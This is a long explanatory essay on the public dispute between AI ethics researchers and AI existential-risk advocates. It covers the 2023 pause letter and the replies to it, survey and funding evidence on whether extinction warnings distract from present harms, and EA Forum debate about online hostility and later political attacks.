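The pause letter that Gebru and her co-authors opposed came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The institute dated it 22 March 2023 and published it on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and more than 30,000 others eventually signed too. Critics had already complained that warnings about existential risk from AI draw attention, money or regulation away from harms already happening, and the letter made this distraction claim the main public argument between the two groups. Gebru's Wired essay had made a similar point about research funding four months before the letter.

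### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, while other AI research continued. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

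The signatories also listed what they wanted from AI governance more broadly:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight of very capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and provenance records, which help people tell real media from synthetic media
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical AI safety research
- institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption

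Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction could support most of this list but would find the reasons given for it harder to accept. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate all jobs, but also whether they should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Its first sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and a footnote there cited twelve works as evidence of the risks, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

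The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had no part in the drafting, according to the institute's president, Max Tegmark, although the Musk Foundation is a major donor.

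### The reply from the *Stochastic Parrots* authors

Several of the cited researchers objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted. Another of the twelve works, co-written by Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, argued that current uses of AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She pointed out that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse.

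Tegmark replied that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. *Stochastic Parrots* was a poor fit even by that standard. It gives evidence that language models can harm society, but its authors compare these models to parrots and would not have endorsed a sentence about human-competitive intelligence.

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a joint reply through DAIR (2023) on 31 March, three days after the letter appeared. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI alone. They also supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking and provenance, and noted that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. The table compares the two texts.

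| Question | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and provenance records | The same, so that people always know when they are seeing it |
| Responsibility | Liability, audits and certification | Companies answer for what their systems produce |
| Openness | Outside experts audit shared safety rules | Companies document and disclose training data and model designs |
| Who decides | Not unelected technology leaders | Not academics who depend on Silicon Valley money either; the people most affected should have a say |
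| Main danger | "Powerful digital minds" that nobody can reliably control | Companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power |

The texts are close enough on the first three rows that their authors could have written a joint set of demands, but the texts differ completely on the last row. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors consider talk of digital minds harmful in itself, because it leads people to trust a chatbot's output and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. They therefore could not overlook the letter's opening for the sake of its policy list. In their view, the letter did some of the damage they had warned about and used their paper as support.

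The reply also turned quickly to motives. Its authors described longtermism as a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, and associated the institute with a future of posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. The letter mentions none of these. It did contain one careless footnote, which listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors objected that eugenics was a real and continuing harm, not a potential one.

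They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms of AI, including the spread of synthetic media. That is too strong, since they had just praised the letter's proposal for watermarks. The complaint is fairer about data workers and discrimination, which the letter doesn't mention. The institute did name discrimination, effects on labour and the concentration of economic power in its FAQ, published the same day as the reply. It called them "deeply concerning" and said that these and the risks from future systems were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Including that passage in the letter would have removed this objection, but not the one to digital minds.

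No leading AI company paused. The institute later organised broader statements on superintelligence.

### Hinton on CNN, and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in early May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought developers in China would carry on regardless. In a CNN (2023) interview on 2 May, Jake Tapper asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton said their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

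Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google employees against a military drone contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said she took Hinton's remark to mean that present harms "aren't existential to me". She added that he had not supported the people who took risks to oppose Google from inside. Mitchell made a similar complaint in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). She was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's departure, and said it was a privilege to skip over discrimination and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off.

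Much of this anger doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Someone could agree that extinction would be worse than discrimination and still think Hinton should have defended a colleague in 2020. His later wording was more careful. Häggström quotes him as saying in August 2023 that superhuman AI was the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination were "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting that last clause when they quoted the comparison in their TESCREAL paper.

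Other researchers used Hinton's warning and the pause letter to argue about priorities. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that experts had been warning about real risks from AI for years and that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Bengio told O'Brien that both the short-term and long-term dangers were very serious.

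On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The sentence avoided the pause letter's disputes over digital minds and watermarks, but it also left out present harms. The organisation mentioned these only in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where it called addressing them "crucial".

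Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Emily Bender responded that such warnings distract from the companies' own practices, including data theft and the spread of bias. Goudarzi asked why people who feared their technology so much kept releasing it.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote a more detailed answer. They accepted that advances in AI might be raising the probability that a future system would wipe out humanity, but denied that this was a global priority, because such priorities should be urgent as well as important. They argued that a person using AI could cause any given harm long before an autonomous system could. They also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once, and that if the danger is further off, more urgent risks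 should come first.

This leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away and preparation will take about as long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had something like this in mind when he compared AI to pandemics before COVID-19. But the dilemma is still a problem for the executives, who signed the warning and kept building AI.

### What the distraction claim says

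The distraction claim is that warnings about existential risk cause work on present harms to get less of some resource than it otherwise would. Lazar and colleagues mainly made a claim about priorities, which can be true even if the warnings have taken nothing away from that work. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise concedes that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first, partly because researchers' resources are limited.

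The resource in question could be any of four things:

- attention: news coverage, and how much the public worries
- money: grants and research budgets
- talent: what students and researchers choose to work on
- regulation: the time legislators spend, and the duties they write into law

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For instance, newspapers might cover discrimination as much as ever while the most capable students go into AI safety.

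Critics have proposed several ways that extinction warnings might distract from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Lajoie and Sridhar wrote with Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of all-powerful AI makes countries compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

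Even if public attention is finite, extinction risk and present harms can both get more of it, because total attention to the dangers of AI can grow. Suppose that the public gives these dangers 100 units of attention, 80 of which go to present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, the total rises to 200 units and the share for present harms falls to 50%, or 100 units. Researchers could then disagree about whether work on present harms is losing attention, depending on whether they look at its share or the total it receives.

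Even the rising total doesn't refute the distraction claim, because present harms might have received more attention without the warnings. ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story. If it alone would have raised total attention to 200 units, with 80% still going to present harms, those harms would have received 160 units, 60 more than with the warnings. If the total would have reached only 120 units, they would have received 96, 4 fewer than with the warnings. In this example, the warnings increased attention to present harms if the total without them would have stayed below 125 units.

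Häggström describes two possibilities. If AI safety and AI ethics draw on a fixed pool, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But attention to safety may also make people care more about the consequences of AI as a whole, perhaps enough to leave ethics better off. He considers this an empirical question and notes that critics have asserted the answer with more confidence than the evidence allows.

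### Experiments on public worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test so far. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

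Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, the control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

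The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim holds for public worry, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

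| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

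Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. The one clearly significant effect was in the opposite direction: existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the potential impact of both about equally.

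This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, but it doesn't show what months of coverage would do. More importantly, participants could rate every danger highly, while an editor, a foundation or a parliamentary committee has to choose which dangers to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition and support AI policies, but they used only the three kinds of rating to test the distraction claim.

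Hoes cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". On the safety side, the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But a survey of the public cannot show whether extinction warnings divert money or legislation from present harms.

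Häggström cites a smaller experiment that bears more directly on policy. Its 82 respondents answered questions about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those asked about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias, and no other comparison showed a significant effect. The sample is too small to settle much, but the results show no sign of distraction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings were too weak to draw the public's attention away from present harms, and campaigners who want AI regulated, whatever their reason, have been leading with the less effective message.

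### Grants, searches and laws

Häggström draws on an analysis of several indicators, including money and regulation, and concludes that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially between the spring of 2023 and the end of that year. He warns that too many other things were changing to establish the cause.

The grants are the most concrete of these indicators. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but did not say over what period.

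Online interest in present harms from AI showed no obvious decline. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained followers on X faster around the time extinction was in the news. In a statistical model of Google searches, higher interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat fewer for copyright. For most other topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates rely on the unlikely assumption that nothing other than general interest in AI drove both kinds of search.

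These figures make a collapse in funding for AI ethics implausible, at least in 2023, but they don't rule out that funding would have grown faster without the warnings. Two organisations' grants are also a small sample, and foundations often decide on grants months before they announce them. No comparable figures exist for talent, although complaints that the warnings drew talent away were also common. In July 2023 the Washington Post published an article on how elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on an AI apocalypse.

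The evidence from regulation is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the dangers of very capable models. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit, held days after Biden signed the order, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the remaining one had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so giving more of them to one subject leaves fewer for others. The organisers responded that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

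A House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

### The claim as a formal argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim as a formal argument in order to test each step. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

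- more hype and investment
- technology executives who dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians who concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI

The second premise is that if these effects exist, discussing existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussing existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

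Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", and they find its causal step weakest. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by downplaying risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

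But their point about ChatGPT also weakens their own case. If ChatGPT explains the rise in investment, it may equally explain the continued interest in AI ethics, which they offer as evidence against distraction. Newsom's veto is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that he did not neglect present harms for the sake of future ones, but legislators had already spent much of a session on a bill that never became law. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it gives skeptical readers a reason to check the examples.

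Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want regulators to make companies remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while some accounts of existential risk imply that this would do little good. A regulator with only one team of inspectors would have to choose which concern to prioritize.

The best version of the distraction claim that survives this evidence is that talk of extinction gives more power over policy to the executives and technologists who say they can prevent it, because governments consult them on the subject. This could be true even if the public worries about bias as much as ever. Lazar and colleagues argued that the executives who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would cement their own power. Nature's editors and Kak made a related complaint about who gets to speak. None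 of the experiments or indicators tests this version of the claim. A proper test might compare who gave evidence to legislators, and what duties the resulting laws imposed, before and after the spring of 2023.

One problem with this version is that AI executives also made the distraction claim. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of extinction harmed practical policy efforts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. If a warning is suspect because it suits some companies, the distraction claim is suspect too, because other companies would rather nobody discussed limits on powerful models.

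### How much depends on whether the risk is real

Häggström thinks the deeper issue is whether AI could wipe out humanity. He accepts that if Whittaker is right to call the danger a ghost story, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if the danger is real, he thinks efforts to stop people talking about it are misguided. He finds it convincing that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, may be built soon, and may have dangerous goals unless developers take great care.

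Häggström also found the complaints less symmetrical than he had expected. AI ethicists often ask AI safety researchers to stop raising their concerns, but he found few requests in the other direction. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), for instance, takes the doomsday risks seriously but argues that people should discuss present harms too. Häggström reads the asymmetry as a point in favour of the safety side. It may also reflect how much public attention each side received in 2023, since people whose warning was signed by the chief executives of the leading AI companies have little reason to complain of being ignored.

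In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to Nature's editorial, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold weather made the launch too dangerous, but Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could destroy the species. He concludes that Nature's editors could not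 have had the expertise needed to dismiss the danger with such certainty.

Price makes a strong case against ignoring the risk, but his principle doesn't settle how to divide a budget. A funder could accept it and still think the next million dollars would do more good if spent on auditing welfare algorithms, particularly if nobody yet knows how to reduce the larger risk. Price recommends dealing with both kinds of risk together, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation. Lazar and colleagues, who disagree with him about prioritising extinction, also wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones.

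## Hostile exchanges on social media and their part in the dispute

Many researchers know the dispute mainly from Twitter (called X since July 2023), where posts are short and often angry, unlike the long, polite essays in which Price and Lazar disagree about extinction. People in AI safety tend to think the hostility comes almost entirely from AI ethics, while critics in AI ethics tend to think they are answering people with far more money and influence. EA Forum members debated both views in an unusually candid discussion in September 2023.

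### The Politico report

On 15 September 2023, James Herbert, who worked for EA Netherlands, responded to a new Politico report on effective altruists' influence over British AI policy. In *James Herbert's Quick takes*, Herbert (2023) called the report "fairly negative" and asked whether the movement's own strategy invited such coverage. He thought the report hinted at a covert group with undue influence over a government, and he worried that officials would start to avoid anyone connected with EA.

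One member had stopped reading at the claim that "EAs broadly believe super-intelligent AI should be pursued at all costs". Herbert called the claim incredibly inaccurate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had heard similar claims from people he expected to know better, and suggested surveying effective altruists to settle the question. Another member suspected a survey would not entirely convince some people. Some rationalists do think superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, and effective altruists have close ties to them. Gebru would probably be unconvinced, since she judges EA by what the companies it helped to fund have built.

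Several members took the report as a sign of success. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected more and higher-profile criticism, because existential risk had gone from an oddity to a reason for licensing AI developers and perhaps restricting open-source models, which would affect other people's work. Another member thought that having the British government take the risk seriously was well worth a few negative articles.

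Josh Morrison agreed that influence makes such articles inevitable but wanted effective altruists to do something about them. He thought that most of the criticism came from AI ethics and that effective altruists working on AI should therefore help ethics researchers achieve their goals. The other members argued about whether this was possible.

### Who attacks whom

David Mathers, another member, asked Morrison for examples of progress, since some prominent critics believed the worst of effective altruists. Mathers was happy to work with the many sensible people in AI ethics but doubted that this would stop the harshest critics from supplying quotes to journalists. A member writing as JWS was more pessimistic and expected Gebru never to view EA positively. JWS also named the philosophers Seth Lazar and Shannon Vallor, who had both posted threads against longtermism. JWS had not seen hostility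 from AI safety towards AI ethics and had "only ever seen the reverse".

JWS admitted that this sample was certainly biased. JWS didn't use Twitter and found the exchanges there hard to trace, so the posts JWS saw were probably ones that other people thought worth sharing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written papers with an ethics researcher, gave the best evidence that the contempt is mutual. He told colleagues in that field that they would never persuade a few of the most committed safety people that work on justice and bias was anything but a trivial waste of time. This is one man's report about "a few" people, but unlike most people on the Forum, he hears what members of each group say when the other group isn't listening.

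In the same discussion, about two hours after JWS's comment, another member dismissed a whole group of academic philosophers who criticise EA, questioning both their motives and their grasp of the technology. The same member thought Gebru and her colleagues were more technically skilled and would make better partners, despite their harsher rhetoric. An ethics researcher who read the comment would have had good reason to think the hostility was mutual.

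A member called quinn asked why people gave so much weight to loud accounts on Twitter, and reported seeing no evidence that most people who attend FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, were hostile. Remmelt, a member who counted himself part of the AI safety community, replied that FAccT draws mostly a different group from the ethics researchers who come from marginalised communities or actively assist them. If that is right, the critics JWS had in mind don't represent the field, and they may be hostile even if people at FAccT are friendly. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that it isn't necessary to convince everyone. He wanted a core of cooperative work and named several joint papers as a start.

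### Counting posts and counting harms

Remmelt accepted that on Twitter ethics researchers explicitly criticise safety researchers more than safety researchers criticise them. He argued that this comparison left out what had happened before. AI ethics researchers believed that people in AI safety had helped to develop general-purpose models and had drawn attention away from the damage those models do. AI safety had also had much more influence over the large AI companies than AI ethics had. So the critics were responding "with words to harms", which they believed would continue unless they applied public pressure.

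Each side can sincerely see itself as the one under attack. A safety researcher who counts hostile posts since 2020 will probably find that most came from AI ethics researchers and few from her own colleagues. An ethics researcher might instead look at who funded OpenAI and Anthropic, who released larger and larger models, and whom governments consulted about them. The ethics researcher would then see a thread attacking longtermists as a late reply to those decisions, while the safety researcher would see it as unprovoked because she had no part in them.

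Remmelt's account explains the anger well but only partly justifies it. The claim about influence is well supported, since worry about AGI was part of the reason for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for the claim about distraction is much weaker. Remmelt also attributes the harm to "some key people in AI Safety", while the criticism often falls on everyone connected with EA, including people who want AI companies to stop.

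Remmelt expected downvotes, but the comment ended with a score of 19, one more than JWS's. JWS thanked Remmelt for it and said they would continue by private message. At least one exchange about hostility ended well, although Twitter users would not have seen it.

### How social media rewards and exaggerates anger

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise outrage, then used it to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had posted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly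 removed from a plane.

When people's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This effect is small, but it could build up over months, and feedback on a well-known account can rise much more than twofold. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, people responded less to likes and seem to have followed the norms around them. A researcher who joins a circle that already scorns the other camp might therefore adopt its tone even without getting more likes or shares.

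Readers also overestimate how angry other people are. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, contacted people within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it, on a seven-point scale. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

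The researchers then showed 600 people one of two simulated feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained tweets that readers tended to misjudge. Participants who saw that feed thought the network was angrier. In another experiment, a feed of this kind also made the network seem more extreme and more hostile to the opposing party.

The 0.6-point gap may come from the authors rather than the readers. As Brady and colleagues point out, authors may write more angrily than they feel because outrage wins approval from their own group. Either way, someone in AI safety who reads a furious thread by an ethics researcher may overestimate how much its author hates them, and the same would be true in reverse.

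Posts about opponents also spread further than other posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as the name of one of its politicians, raised the odds of a share or retweet by about 67%. The increase was 35–57% for the news organisations and 65–180% for members of Congress, and these words predicted sharing better than emotional language did. The analysis did not measure whether the references were insulting, but posts containing them also drew many more "angry" reactions on Facebook.

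This might distort one camp's view of the other. Suppose ethics researchers write 100 posts, 10 of them about AI safety, and readers share those 10 posts 67% more often than the rest. About 16% of the shares would then be of posts about AI safety. That distortion is modest, but it grows if people share only the angriest of the 10, and someone like JWS, who relies on what others share, would see little else.

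None of these studies examined AI researchers. Their evidence comes mostly from American political discussion, which involves millions of strangers and two parties competing for office. AI safety and AI ethics are much smaller fields, whose members have professional reputations to protect and may meet each other at work, which could restrain them. But researchers get likes and shares too, and some clearly identify with a camp. The mechanisms probably operate in this dispute as well, but nobody knows how strongly.

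No systematic study of posts in this dispute seems to exist, so JWS's impression and quinn's doubts about it remain untested. A researcher could test them by sampling posts from people who publish in each field, including the quiet ones, and coding whom each post criticises and in what tone. Asking the people who wrote the posts how angry they had been, as Brady's team did, would show how much of the hostility readers imagine. JWS wanted something similar, a map of AI researchers' beliefs, and conceded that it is easy to overgeneralise from a few examples.

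### How effective altruists handled publicity

Herbert thought EA had made itself vulnerable by concentrating on what he called the inside game (influencing policy through officials and experts), and he wanted more of the outside game (winning public support). He also thought it was probably wrong for a small group to try to guide society without wider participation. Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar point in their reply to the pause letter, saying that the people most affected by AI should have a say.

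EA had invested little in public relations. The Centre for Effective Altruism had no head of communications until September 2022, about two months before FTX went bankrupt. Herbert said that national groups like his could not afford to hire campaign staff. The Centre also advised local organisers to concentrate on their most committed members instead of "just shifting some choices of many people". It reasoned that the world's biggest problems lacked talented people willing to take significant action. This is a sensible way to recruit researchers, but it leaves few outsiders who know the movement well enough to defend it.

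The School for Moral Ambition, which the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman helped to start, took a more public approach. In the 90 days before its launch in March 2024, it gained 13,800 followers on LinkedIn, while 80,000 Hours, EA's best-known careers organisation, gained 1,200. Bregman borrowed ideas from EA, but his book has a chapter criticising the movement that features Bankman-Fried. Herbert regretted that EA had lost the support of potential allies like him because of the scandal. Another member cautioned that popularity on social media is different from deep engagement, which is fair, since following an organisation on LinkedIn takes very little commitment.

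Others defended the inside game. Chris Leong argued that it had been remarkably successful in Britain and had improved humanity's chances enough to justify the risk of a backlash. He supported public outreach through books and podcasts as a lower priority, and wanted special efforts to reach either side of politics if it turned hostile. Daniel_Eth, another member, thought opponents would find a way to attack any strategy, calling a small group a conspiracy and a large one an uninformed mob.

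Neither of them dealt with the secrecy that the inside game seemed to encourage. Herbert wrote that many effective altruists he knew in policy work felt they had to hide their involvement. The host of an event in Brussels had asked him not to mention that he worked for EA Netherlands, for fear that opponents would use the link to discredit the organisers. Another member had heard similar things from people in US policy. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest a vicious circle in which people hide their ties because critics find such ties suspicious, and the ties a journalist uncovers look more suspicious because they were hidden.

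### Attacks from the right

In September 2023, Morrison also predicted that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, would become politically controversial in the way that George Soros, the investor and liberal donor, already was. Herbert feared something worse, because Soros had enemies such as Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, but outlets like Politico and the Financial Times praised him, whereas Politico was already attacking EA and people like Orbán ignored it. Morrison was correct about the controversy, but much of it came from the political right, which Herbert had thought didn't care.

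In November 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global campaign to frighten people about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025). The reply was that the funding supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and its potential. The poll cannot show that the funding caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how their governments and media present AI. Message tests by Trippenbach and her colleagues also suggest that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. If so, the funding can't have had much effect.

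The attacks grew in the autumn of 2026. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay in September. Altman and Musk agreed, but Trump rejected the idea. AFP reports that the Daily Caller, a conservative outlet, then wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", and that a White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to their concern for animals. Herbert had wanted to avoid this kind of conspiracy story. But the people telling it object to AI regulation itself, so a more public EA would probably not have satisfied them.

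Some of these charges resemble those made by AI ethics researchers. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* includes Sacks and Marc Andreessen among the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The table compares their case with Gebru's.

| Subject | Gebru's criticism | Accelerationists' criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Their money steers research towards AGI | Their money paid for a publicity campaign against AI |
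| AI companies | They talk up the danger to attract investors and contracts | They talk up the danger to get regulation that crushes smaller rivals |
| Remedy | Make companies answer for present harms | Regulate as little as possible |

Both groups of critics distrust the donors and think companies exploit talk of danger, but they propose opposite remedies. An effective altruist who hears the first two complaints from both sides might well feel surrounded and overlook the third row, where EA is often closer to Gebru than to Sacks.

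The EA movement has responded mainly by explaining itself. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up because people were curious, and stressed that global health had for many years received much more EA money than AI. The funding history corrects the impression that EA is only about AI, but it doesn't answer critics in AI ethics, who object to the influence that the AI money has bought. Explaining EA is also difficult because nobody can speak for all of it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the donation platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, although "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

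Even changes to EA's introductory website caused some friction. In November 2025 Herbert noticed that its list of guiding principles had changed without announcement. The new list left out "prioritisation", "open truthseeking" and "collaborative spirit", and included "scope sensitivity" and "scout mindset", which he thought was more jargon. Agnes Stenlund, who had worked on the update, explained that she had left out the paragraph about collaboration by mistake, and put it back.

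### Whether criticism from AI ethics has eased

Press accounts of the AI debate have changed along with the politics. SBS's *인공지능 전쟁에 참전한 세력들 모두가 추구하는 그것*, the Korean version of a September 2023 New York Times essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, put AI ethics researchers in their own camp, the "reformers", opposed to "doomsayers" such as Hinton and Bengio. It described the factions as attacking each other through letters, opinion pieces and social media threads in a struggle over power and resources. In September 2026 The New York Times divided people mainly by whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up, with a third group in between, and The Standard used a similar division, so neither had an obvious place for someone whose main concern is a biased hiring program.

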